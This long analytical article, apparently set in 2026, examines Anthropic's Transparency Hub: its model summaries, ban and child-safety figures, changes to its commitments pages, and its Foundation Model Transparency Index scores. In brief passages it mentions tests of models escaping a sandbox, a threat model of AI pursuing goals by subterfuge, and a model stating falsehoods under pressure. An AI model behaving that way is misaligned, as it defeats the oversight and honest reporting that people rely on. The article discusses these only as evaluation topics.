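# Critiques of Anthropic's Transparency Hub: what it leaves out and what outsiders can check

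## What the Transparency Hub publishes

The Transparency Hub is a set of public web pages written by Anthropic, the artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. The pages summarise how the company tests its models, enforces its rules of use, and keeps the safety promises it has made to governments and other bodies. The hub has three parts: Model Report, System Trust and Reporting, and Voluntary Commitments. Much of its content is condensed from longer documents that Anthropic publishes elsewhere.

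Anthropic also uses the hub to answer questions from outside. It takes part in a reporting scheme for the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and the OECD publishes the companies' answers. In April 2025 Anthropic answered questions on training data and copyright mainly by referring readers to the Model Report. The entry there for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time, covers the subject in one short paragraph, and much of the criticism is about whether such a paragraph is enough. It lists four broad categories of data, describes in one sentence how the company's web crawler treats site owners' instructions, and states that Anthropic did not train the model on users' prompts or outputs.

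### From one page to three parts

The hub began in November 2024 as a single page of commitments called the Voluntary Commitment Hub. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that Anthropic had "quietly published" 72 commitments from the previous 16 months. The company's policy chief suggested that the effort could start standard-setting for the industry.

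An archived version of Anthropic's commitments page is dated 19 November 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), but it includes later material. It describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project the company launched in February 2025, and links at the bottom to a page called "Platform Security", whose first version is dated 27 February 2025. Anthropic therefore kept editing the commitments page for about three months without changing its date, so the archived version is an imperfect record of what the company had published in November 2024.

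Anthropic expanded the hub on 27 February 2025. Plushcap's *February 2025 Summaries* (2025), an aggregator's digest of the company's blog, says the launch post presented one framework for the many documentation requirements of different pledges and transparency schemes. Anthropic (2025) published its first enforcement figures the same day, on the Platform Security page. By 7 August Anthropic (2025) had renamed that page System Trust and Reporting. The company's answers for the OECD cite the Model Report, so it was in place by April 2025.

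### The Model Report

The latest date on the Model Report is 2 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Readers select a model and see a summary table, followed by a selection of safety test results. The table for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model from September 2026, has eight rows and condenses the model's system card, the long technical document that Anthropic publishes with a model.

| Row | What it contains for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
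|---|---|
| Model description | A cheaper, faster companion to Claude Opus 5.5, best at well-defined everyday work such as bug fixes, documents and spreadsheets |
| Benchmarked capabilities | No scores, only a pointer to Section 8 of the system card |
| Acceptable uses | A link to the Usage Policy |
| Release date | September 2026 |
| Modalities | Text, dictation and images in; text and diagrams out |
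| Model architecture and training methodology | Pretraining on "large, diverse datasets", then further training towards the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave |
| Training data | Public internet material, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data from other models; possibly user data from feedback, bug reports or users who gave permission; deduplication and classification as cleaning methods |
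| Testing methods and results | The same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5; a "CB-1" capability rating; a note that "autonomy threat model 1" applies |

The architecture row contains nothing about architecture. The last row uses jargon that Anthropic explains unevenly. The text under the table defines CB-1, the rating for a model that could give substantial help to a person with only basic technical training who wanted to produce a chemical or biological weapon of a known type. The definition of autonomy threat model 1 is ten tables further down, in the entry for Claude Opus 4.7. That threat model concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to pursue goals on their own and by subterfuge.

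The table for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has twelve rows. The extra four cover where customers can get the model, how to integrate it, its knowledge cutoff date, and the software and hardware Anthropic used to develop it. Anthropic (2025) used the same twelve rows for Claude 4 in June 2025. The tables for the five models Anthropic released in September and October 2026 lack those four rows, and the page contains no explanation of the change.

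Below the table for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports results on political even-handedness, honesty and catastrophic risk, some in considerable detail. To test even-handedness, it gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides, and had another Claude model grade the answers. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% through the developer interface and 99.0% on claude.ai. Anthropic also reports unflattering results, including that Sonnet 5.5 did worse than its predecessor on a public test of whether a model will, under pressure, state something it believes to be false.

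But the hub reports different tests for different models. The entry for Claude Haiku 5.5 covers election integrity and safety when the model acts as an agent, while the entry for Opus 5.5 covers disordered eating and attempts to escape a sandbox, a walled-off computer environment. Anthropic calls the summaries "select" and refers readers to the full system card for the rest. The hub is therefore a poor place to compare two models, and a result missing from it may well be in the card. For example, the hub entry for Claude Opus 4.8 has one sentence on the risk categories under which Anthropic released the model and no section on the evaluations for catastrophic risk, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model puts those evaluations first in the executive summary.

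Some of the text also appears to have been copied hastily. A passage on a hacking benchmark credits researchers at "UC Santa 50 Barbara", where the 50 looks like a page number from the system card. Under "Agentic Coding", the entry for Claude Fable 5.1 opens with a stray paragraph about how an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, performed in two simulated influence campaigns. These errors don't change any findings, but the system card is a safer source for numbers.

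The page has nineteen tables, running from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026). Claude Opus 4.1 gets only a note. The page's date of 2 October fits the newest entry but not the company's current range. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 under 9 November 2026, but a copy of the Model Report from 28 November still had no entry for either. For at least nineteen days, the hub had no summary of the models that the company was advertising as its most capable. An earlier version of the page seems to have included a model newer than its stated date. In a copy on a third-party site, Anthropic (2026) has the date 20 February 2026 above a table for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April.

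Entries can also go out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in unintended ways, from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. Anthropic explains the change in newer entries, but the July entry for Opus 5 still has "very low" with no note. Anthropic has updated old entries for other reasons, such as to mark Claude 4 as retired.

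### System Trust and Reporting

This part deals with what people do on Anthropic's services and how the company responds. Anthropic (2026) last updated it on 23 July 2026. Most of the headline numbers cover half a year, with links to earlier periods, and they are of these kinds:

- accounts banned, appeals against bans, and appeals that succeeded
- reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, split by how Anthropic found the material: by matching files against known images, by a classifier that looks for new ones, or through other signs of abuse such as grooming
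- requests for user data from governments and law enforcement, in separate documents
- content moderation and complaints on the features of claude.ai that fall under the European Union's Digital Services Act, again in separate documents

In July 2026, the ban and child-safety figures ran through June, while the latest report on government requests stopped at December 2025. The page also links to Anthropic's protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to its threat intelligence reports, which are narrative accounts of misuse. The January version (Anthropic, 2026) linked to three of these reports, including one on a cyber espionage campaign that AI had largely orchestrated.

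### Voluntary Commitments

The oldest part of the hub is now its longest essay. Anthropic (2026) arranges the page, also last updated on 23 July 2026, by theme: risk assessment and mitigation, cybersecurity and privacy, public awareness, and societal impact, followed by a block on child safety and sexual imagery, elections, and terrorist content. Each theme has short sections on what the company does. Nearly every section has a line below it, headed "Related Commitments", that tags the outside pledges relevant to the section. The section on risk identification, for example, is tagged with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The tags across the page name nine pledges. A promise to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by the company's data centres has no tag.

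Anthropic says it chose this layout because the pledges overlap, so going through them one by one would be repetitive. As a result, readers cannot look up a single promise and see its status. Someone who wants to know whether Anthropic has kept a particular undertaking in, say, the G7 code must find it in the code and then search the hub for a passage that seems to address it. The wording can also be loose. The list of risk assessment methods follows the phrase "we may employ the following techniques", which does not commit the company to using any of them in a given case.

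The page ends with an archive in half-yearly blocks, starting with January to June 2025. One archived version, dated 28 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), has much the same layout. The archive lets outsiders follow changes in the list of pledges, including the removal of White House commitments that first brought the page to wider notice.

### The documents behind the hub

The hub constantly refers to other publications, most of which Anthropic describes on the commitments page. They relate to the hub as follows.

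- System cards come out with each new model family, and the Model Report is a condensed version of them.
- The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, in force in one version or another since September 2023, and it supplies the thresholds that the Model Report applies to each model.
- The Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), from December 2025, sets out how the company meets SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and other legal requirements; the hub describes it alongside the RSP.
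- Risk Reports assess the dangers of Anthropic's systems as a whole every three to six months, and the Model Report takes its overall risk levels from them; the company describes them as subject to review by independent outside parties.
- The Trust Center is a separate site for security attestations and compliance certificates, which the hub links to and which Anthropic lists apart from it in the menu of its website.

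Many critics studied a system card or a Risk Report and never mention the hub, so their findings apply to the hub only where it repeats the same material.

### Disclosure, completeness and verification

A complaint that the hub is not transparent can mean several things, and the evidence needed to support it differs in each case.

Some critics complain that Anthropic has not disclosed a fact at all, which they can settle by reading the Hub's pages. For example, none of the nineteen tables gives a figure for training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The closest entry is the software and hardware row for models such as Opus 5, which names three cloud providers and three programming frameworks.

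Completeness is harder to judge. The hub's training data row for Sonnet 5.5 mentions "public and private datasets" but names no dataset and gives no sizes or proportions, so the phrase could cover almost anything. To call that incomplete, a critic needs a standard for what a full answer would contain, which a checklist can provide. Anthropic publishes a separate summary of training data for Opus 5 outside the hub, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gives that summary different marks for clarity, completeness and correctness.

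A disclosure can be complete without outsiders being able to confirm it. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but only Anthropic holds the records behind that figure. Confirming it would take an audit by an independent party with access to those records, and the hub page has no sign of one. The count of reports to NCMEC is a little different, because NCMEC receives the reports and could check the number. Anthropic accepts the general principle that outsiders should be able to check its claims. In the foreword to the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes of its progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnerships* page announced a plan with the consultancy Accenture to place outside evaluators within the company.

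### Who the critics are

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' published policies. When the White House commitments disappeared from the hub, the group pointed out that they had contained no time limit, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what AI companies do about safety and whether they keep their promises. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a university-led project, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no disclosure questions. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* draws on the Claude 4 system card for the first question, which covers how Anthropic acquires data. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments.

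## Comparing versions of the hub over time

Anthropic rewrites the hub's pages in place, so visitors see only the latest wording. Older copies remain on the company's servers as PDFs, and anyone can compare them to see what changed. In the best-known example, the Midas Project reported in March 2025 that a set of promises to the White House had disappeared from the commitments page.

### The White House commitments

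Anthropic was one of seven companies that made these promises in July 2023, under President Biden. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and support using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

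By early March 2025, the hub no longer had an entry for these commitments. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the Midas Project described the deletion in a series of posts on X. The group said the deleted commitments included promises to share information about risk and to research bias and discrimination. A separate White House pledge from 2024, on AI-generated sexual images, stayed on the page. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, the group's dashboard for tracking such changes and policy violations.

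The commitments were separate from Biden's executive order on AI, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that they outlasted it. But President Trump had recently revoked the order, so the timing invited a political reading. The Midas Project is nearly right that the commitments had no time limit. The White House text gives no end date and doesn't tie them to a particular administration, but the companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The United States had no such federal rules in March 2025. California's SB 53 now requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but it would be a stretch to say it replaces the promises about watermarking or research on bias.

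Deleting the entry did not in itself break a promise. Wang and colleagues note that the companies never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their word, except for the reports on their models. The White House also set up no mechanism to monitor them. The deletion still matters because, without an official monitor, a company's own website is one of the few places where the public can find out which promises the company still accepts.

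Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same thread on X that this "isn't a change in substance". He acknowledged that it had caused confusion and said that the company was working on a fix. He also wrote, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." People of Color in Tech summarised the reply as saying that the removal was unintentional, but in the words it quoted, Clark did not say that or explain how the text came to disappear.

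### Whether the commitments came back

The 2023 White House commitments reappear in the version of 28 August 2025, where Anthropic lists them fourth among eight pledges at the end of the page.

Before the deletion, the original page very probably included the White House commitments, since the promises that Swift reported on in November 2024 went back to July 2023. The archived file dated 19 November 2024 also lists them, but it contains material from late February 2025. Anthropic could have saved that file just before the deletion or after the repair, so it doesn't help establish how long the entry was missing.

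In August 2025, the restored entry for the 2023 White House commitments was the only one of the eight listed pledges that didn't appear in any of the page's "Related Commitments" tags. The file dated November 2024 has the same gap. Readers could therefore see that Anthropic had made these promises, but not which of its practices it counted towards them. Anthropic may have removed the tags and the list entry together, then restored only the entry. A copy of the page from before late February 2025 would settle this.

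In July 2026 Anthropic still had no tag for the 2023 commitments, although the tags by then covered nine other pledges. The missing tag doesn't prove that the company has dropped the commitments again, since the August 2025 list included them without a tag. The page also describes much of what they cover, including red-teaming, bug bounties and information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it doesn't link these practices to the commitments.

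The page now has an archive, which the August 2025 version did not. This partly answers the complaint about unannounced changes, because outsiders no longer depend on a watchdog having saved a copy. But the archive doesn't list changes, and it keeps only one copy for each half-year, so an entry could be removed in March and restored in April without the archive showing it. Neither the August 2025 nor the July 2026 page has a note that the White House commitments were ever missing.

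The dates on the copies are also unreliable, and not just for the November 2024 file. The System Trust and Reporting page is dated 29 January 2026 but links to an EU report dated February 2026, so Anthropic apparently edited that page too without changing its date.

### Quieter changes of wording

The same files contain changes that matter more to most users than the White House entry. In the November 2024 version, Anthropic states that by default it does not train its models on prompts or outputs from free users, paying subscribers or business customers. By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced this with a statement that customers can opt out of model training in their account settings, which implies that it may train on some customers' data unless they object. Anthropic does not note the change on the page, so someone who relied on the hub alone would find it only by comparing versions.

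Other passages have barely changed. In the file dated November 2024, Anthropic was "implementing" a tool to detect intimate images shared without consent, and it was still implementing one in August 2025 and July 2026. Work on child abuse material went faster. A tool for detecting previously unknown images was forthcoming in August 2025 and in use by July 2026. In August 2025, Anthropic was also "in the process of adopting" measures to keep such material out of its training data, and by July 2026 it was applying filters to "some of our datasets".

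Anthropic's promise to document its models became narrower, or at least more consistent. In the older file, Anthropic promised a model card with "each new model release" in one place and only with each new model family in another. By August 2025, it had settled on the second version.

An unchanged sentence can also mislead readers when the policy it describes has changed. In all three versions, Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy with the same promise, that when models reach certain capability thresholds "we will implement additional safeguards". The July 2026 page adds that the company updated the policy in February 2026 to reflect its "current understanding of AI". Gallagher, who criticizes the policy rather than the hub, writes that this update dropped the core commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. Readers would have to compare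 versions of the policy itself to find that change, because comparing versions of the hub would not reveal it.

### Bans and appeals

The enforcement page links to its earlier figures, so outsiders can combine them into a series that Anthropic does not publish in one place. The last column below shows overturned bans divided by appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
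|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose at a similar rate, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Rounding can't explain this, because even in the least favourable case the success rate of appeals is above 10% in 2026 and below 4.5% in every earlier period.

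Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. Its systems may have caught many more innocent users, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Age checks may also explain it. Anthropic says on its July 2026 commitments page that it disables accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18, and that users can get back in by verifying their age through an outside company, Yoti. The August 2025 version does not mention this procedure. If Anthropic counts these accounts as bans and their return as overturned appeals, many of the 42,000 may be adults who proved their age. Neither page has enough information to tell.

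Dividing the overturned bans by all bans instead gives 0.37% for early 2026, but this does not measure the error rate, because users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans and the figures don't show whether the rest were justified. Many of those accounts presumably belonged to spammers or to people who knew they had broken the rules. Others may have belonged to people who had done nothing wrong but did not know they could appeal, or didn't bother.

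Anthropic made 42,000 mistaken bans in six months if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, or about 1.2 million if the uncontested bans were wrong as often as the contested ones. The true number is probably well below the higher figure, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the published data don't allow a much more precise estimate. The lower figure could also be too low, since Anthropic decides the appeals itself and may have rejected some that deserved to succeed.

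The description of what counts as a violation has also changed. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. In January 2026 it added its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which covers where it offers its services. If the company also began to count more kinds of ban, part of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million reflects the new definition. But it may have counted them all along and only corrected the description. The new wording does not explain the later jump to 11.4 million, because the list of policies was the same in January and July 2026.

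Anthropic has not published a breakdown by type of violation in any version of the hub, though one would clear up much of this. The total combines bans for violations as different as using Claude from an unsupported country and seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic also gives no count of warnings or suspensions, although it lists both among its penalties.

### Child safety reports

Anthropic's reports of child abuse material to NCMEC have grown faster than its bans. The company reported 421 "pieces of content" for the second half of 2024, then 613 and 5,005 for the two halves of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it gave a count of 15,079 "reports" instead. One report can contain several images, so the 2026 figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, and Anthropic does not point this out.

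Detection methods also changed. Until August 2025 the company mentioned only hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with those of known abuse images. By January 2026 it had added classifiers. But in the first half of 2026 the classifier for new images accounted for only 2,018 reports, against 12,614 from hash matching, so it explains a small part of the growth. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean more abuse, because some of the remaining growth could come from having more users or from scanning more products, which Anthropic says it is doing.

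The 2026 figures also don't add up. Anthropic lists a third category, with 193 reports of grooming, trafficking and similar dangers, but the three categories total 14,825, which is 254 short of the stated total. The gap is under 2%, but an auditor would ask about it, and Anthropic doesn't explain it on the page. Anthropic screens some of its training data for abuse material and reports what it finds to NCMEC, and those reports might fall outside the three categories, which seem to be about users. A different cut-off date or a mistake is just as possible.

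### Government requests

The figures on requests for user data are much smaller and more detailed. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two demands for content, such as users' prompts and Claude's answers. They covered eight accounts, and the company provided data both times. It received 20 demands for other information, such as names and email addresses, covering 55 accounts, and provided data in seven cases. It also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts, and no emergency requests. Anthropic reports American national security requests only as a range, after a year's delay. The range for 2024 was 0 to 99.

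This table shows the type of request, the number of accounts involved and how often Anthropic handed over data. A similar table for bans would answer most of the objections to the ban figures.

### Outside figures to compare with

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is of little use for checking the hub's figures. Anthropic compiled both sets of numbers, and the report covers only some features of claude.ai from May to December 2025, before the sharp rises of early 2026. At best it could reveal a gross contradiction, since a count for part of one service over eight months should not exceed the hub's count of the same thing for the whole year.

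NCMEC's yearly counts of the reports it receives from each company are a better test. The 2025 figures are hard to compare because Anthropic counted pieces of content (5,618 over the year), while NCMEC counts reports. If Anthropic keeps to its new unit, reports, the 2026 figures should match in kind, and anyone will be able to add up the two half-years and compare the total with NCMEC's. There is no similar outside count for the ban figures, so comparing archived pages can show that they jumped but not whether they are right.

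## Scoring the disclosures against checklists

A checklist can show which information Anthropic has never published, which comparing old pages with new ones can't. The most detailed checklist is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), whose team scored Anthropic in 2025 on what it had disclosed about Claude 4. The hub was one of several sources, so most of the results are about the company's disclosures in general.

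### How the index works

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT released the third edition on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including how the developer tested and released it, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as usage rules and numbers of users. Each indicator comes with notes on what earns the point and an invented example of a good answer.

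For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports. Anthropic did not, although it had in 2024, so the researchers compiled its initial report from public sources, as they did for five other companies. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same sources for anything the researchers had missed. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and discussed any disagreements. Each company then received its draft scores and could object or supply more evidence. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers at this stage and gained almost ten points.

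Anthropic took an active part in that last stage, and the published report includes its explanations for much of what it withheld. Letting the team write the first draft may still have lowered Anthropic's score, because a company that writes its own report can include facts it has never published. But for 22 of the 34 indicators on building the model, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary, and it would presumably have said the same in its own report.

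The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* relies on it for the finding that transparency declined in 2025. *What Carries Forward?*, an October 2026 study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses 24 of the 2025 edition's indicators. Anthropic's scores therefore describe the company as it was in mid-2025, with a few additions from that autumn.

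### Anthropic's score

Anthropic earned 46 points. Wan and colleagues give the score as 43 in one passage, but the points in Stanford CRFM's indicator-by-indicator report add up to 46, and only 46 is consistent with the published average of 40.69. Anthropic came fourth of the 13 companies, behind IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all of which sell mainly to businesses.

The total hides very uneven results. The table gives the share of available points in some of the areas the index covers.

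| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | IBM | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data (12) | 25% | 8% | 100% | 31% |
| Properties of the data (5) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Compute (9) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| Risks (5) | 60% | 60% | 100% | 32% |
| Measures against those risks (5) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| Who uses the model, and to what effect (7) | 29% | 14% | 86% | 29% |
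| Usage policy and its enforcement (5) | 100% | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| All indicators (100) | 46% | 35% | 95% | 41% |

Anthropic earned 3 of 34 points for its disclosures about building the model, half the median of 6. The points were for listing the ways it acquires data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it, and for telling users that it may train on their data. Anthropic's answer on user data describes notices that let users opt out, but the Claude 4 system card says the data came from users who had opted in, so the answer may describe a later policy than the one that applied to the model's training data.

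OpenAI's scores followed much the same pattern. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not and missed two that OpenAI earned, one for the terms of a bug bounty and one for a policy on deleting user data.

Anthropic's score fell five points from 51 in 2024, but this is poor evidence that it became more secretive. The team rewrote the checklist between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. The team also made several of the old ones stricter. A developer could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for. Anthropic had also written its own report in 2024, and the two editions covered different Claude models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that, of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in the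 second, including Meta, which fell by 29 points, and Mistral, which fell by 37.

### Compute and training data

To earn the point for compute in the final training run, a developer had to report the number of floating-point operations across all stages of training, to one significant figure, and explain how it measured them. The example answer is 5 × 10²⁵, measured by a method from the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs. One significant figure is coarse enough that a developer that used 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations could report 1 × 10²⁶. Anthropic replied that the figure was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property".

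Anthropic gave the same reply to seven of the other eight compute indicators, including training time, energy, carbon emissions and water. The eighth asked who supplies the computers, and nine of the 13 companies answered it well enough to earn the point. Anthropic pointed to its announced partnerships with Google and Amazon but called the split between them confidential. The team gave no point because it was unclear which provider's computers were used to train Claude Opus 4. A company with several suppliers only had to make a reasonable effort to describe the split. The hub's more recent hardware row would probably fail for the same reason, since it lists three cloud providers but not how much each contributed.

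This part of the score may be out of date. International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic released data on automation, agent oversight and safety spending. Safety spending is related to the last compute indicator, which covers how a developer divides its computing power among its teams, but a figure for safety alone would not satisfy that indicator.

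For data size, a developer had to give the amount of data it trained on, to one significant figure and separately for text, images and so on. The example answer is 3 × 10¹² tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, one million images and 500,000 hours of audio. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed their data size. Anthropic again called this information proprietary.

Five further indicators covered where the data came from. For each type, the team wanted the five largest sources by volume.

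| Type of data | Example of a good answer | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The Pile and Common Crawl, two large text collections | Proprietary |
| Data from its own products | A named chatbot and a named social network | Claude users who opted in, without specifying the products |
| Licensed data | The names of the licensors | Proprietary |
| New data made by people | An internal team and a named vendor | Internal teams and various vendors, unnamed |
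| Synthetic data | A named earlier model and a draft of the current one | Proprietary |

Anthropic could have earned at least the point for product data by adding one sentence to define "Claude users." The team withheld that point only because it could not tell whether the term meant users of the consumer chatbot or of other services too. The point for licensed data would have been harder to earn, since IBM was the only company to name its sources.

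### Results without the means to repeat them

Anthropic did better on testing. It earned points for publishing the results of its capability and risk tests when it released the model, for naming the outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks, and for showing how far its safeguards reduced harmful responses. Only four of the 13 companies published risk results at release. However, Anthropic did not publish enough information for an outsider to repeat the tests or judge how independent they were.

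On capabilities, Anthropic answered that it uses standard benchmarks that anyone can find online. The FMTI team replied that a benchmark's questions are only part of a test. For its results on Tau-bench, where a model plays a customer service agent for an airline or a shop, Anthropic had added instructions to the prompt encouraging Claude to reason more, and it had not released the code and prompts it used. The team was right to withhold the point, because changing the prompt can change the score.

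Anthropic gave no answer on train-test overlap, the share of test questions that were already in the training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well without being more capable. None of the 13 companies earned this point, so the failing is industry-wide.

The terms of outside testing are more important for verifying the company's claims. Anthropic named several organisations that had examined Claude Opus 4 before its release, including Apollo Research, Eleos AI Research and the American and British government institutes for AI safety. To earn the point, it also had to disclose any payments and the terms of the testing, such as who controlled publication of the results. A tester is less independent if it needs the company's permission to publish, and readers could not tell whether these testers did. Lists of testers also go out of date. In September 2026, Ruberry (2026) reported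 in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute, presumably the one that had examined Opus 4.

### Anthropic's reasons

Wan and colleagues count 27 indicators for which Anthropic cited proprietary information. The argument is most convincing for compute. Google, which also withheld its figures, argued more fully that the number of operations, combined with details such as the number of parameters, could help competitors work out how it builds its models. If that is right, the same reason applies to energy, carbon and water. In the team's own examples, a developer estimates energy from operations, and emissions and water from energy, so anyone with one of these figures could work backwards to a rough estimate of the others.

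IBM and Writer did publish all of it, and the index shows no sign that this hurt them. But a company whose models are not at the frontier probably gives away less by describing how it trained them, and IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total.

The same reply is much weaker elsewhere. Anthropic used it when asked which languages its training text is in and whether any independent party has direct access to the data. It is hard to see how naming an organisation with access would help a rival. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to say as little as possible about their data. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, but did not mention litigation in its replies. It also did not say that its contracts prevented it from disclosing what it pays for licensed data, although that answer would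 have earned a point.

Anthropic gave a different reason for keeping some of its risk tests private, saying they contain information that could itself be dangerous. This is a good reason to withhold tests about biological weapons, and the checklist is too blunt to allow for it. A developer had to release code and prompts for all its risk tests to earn the point, so withholding one set of questions about pathogens was enough to lose it. Only IBM earned the point, and its published risk results cover categories such as deception, violence and leaks of personal information, where tests are much safer to publish. Still, the danger of some tests doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't release the materials for the harmless ones.

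Anthropic's other argument for keeping tests private was that published tests could end up in training data and become useless. This is a real problem, even for harmless tests, but it justifies withholding the questions more than the code that runs and grades them. The argument would be more persuasive if Anthropic had reported train-test overlap, which would show readers how much contamination had already affected its published scores.

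Anthropic questioned whether several indicators had anything to do with safety or responsibility. It wrote that disclosing licensed data sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible", and made similar remarks about the number of customers with early access and the most popular outside products built on Claude. It has a point, since nobody should read 46 out of 100 as a safety grade, but the FMTI team never meant it as one. Wan and colleagues want transparency for other purposes too, including fair competition and companies' accountability to the public. A publisher wondering whether its articles are in the training data, for example, would want to see the list of licensors.

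Anthropic gave no reason for withholding some facts. When asked for its number of monthly users, its mix of consumers and businesses, its largest business customers and its largest government contracts, it replied each time that it could not disclose the information.

### The hub as an answer to questionnaires

The hub appears in the evidence for 15 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned points on 11 of them. None of the 15 is about how the company built the model. The hub is the only evidence for three of the points Anthropic earned. One is for enforcement statistics, which Anthropic earned by publishing totals for banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans, although the index's example answer breaks violations down by category. Another is for listing its commitments to governments. The third is for ways to detect text written by Claude. Anthropic earned it by acknowledging that it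 does not watermark text, because the index gives points for disclosing a practice whether or not the practice is good.

Some of this evidence is missing for newer models. For the point on where customers can get the model, the report quotes the hub's list of access routes for Claude 4, but Anthropic left that row out of the tables for its newest models. Anthropic would probably keep the point, because its developer documentation gives the same information.

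Anthropic relies on the hub more directly in its answers to other questionnaires. Its answers for the Hiroshima Process refer readers to the hub on many questions, and when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic pointed to the hub as well. Linking avoids repetition and keeps the answers consistent. But a questionnaire is useful because every company has to answer the same question, and a link lets the company substitute whatever it has already chosen to publish. Anthropic also rewrites the hub in place, so a linked answer can change after the company submits the form. The FMTI team asks companies to write self-contained answers instead, which makes gaps easier to see.

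The Future of Life Institute's own assessment is more favourable than the FMTI score. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency" for publishing both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives Claude) and its specification of how the model should behave. This is consistent with the FMTI result, because Anthropic earned full marks there for disclosing how Claude should behave, including its system prompt. The two organisations weighted subjects differently, and a company can lead its industry on one subject while publishing almost nothing about training.

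### What the law now requires

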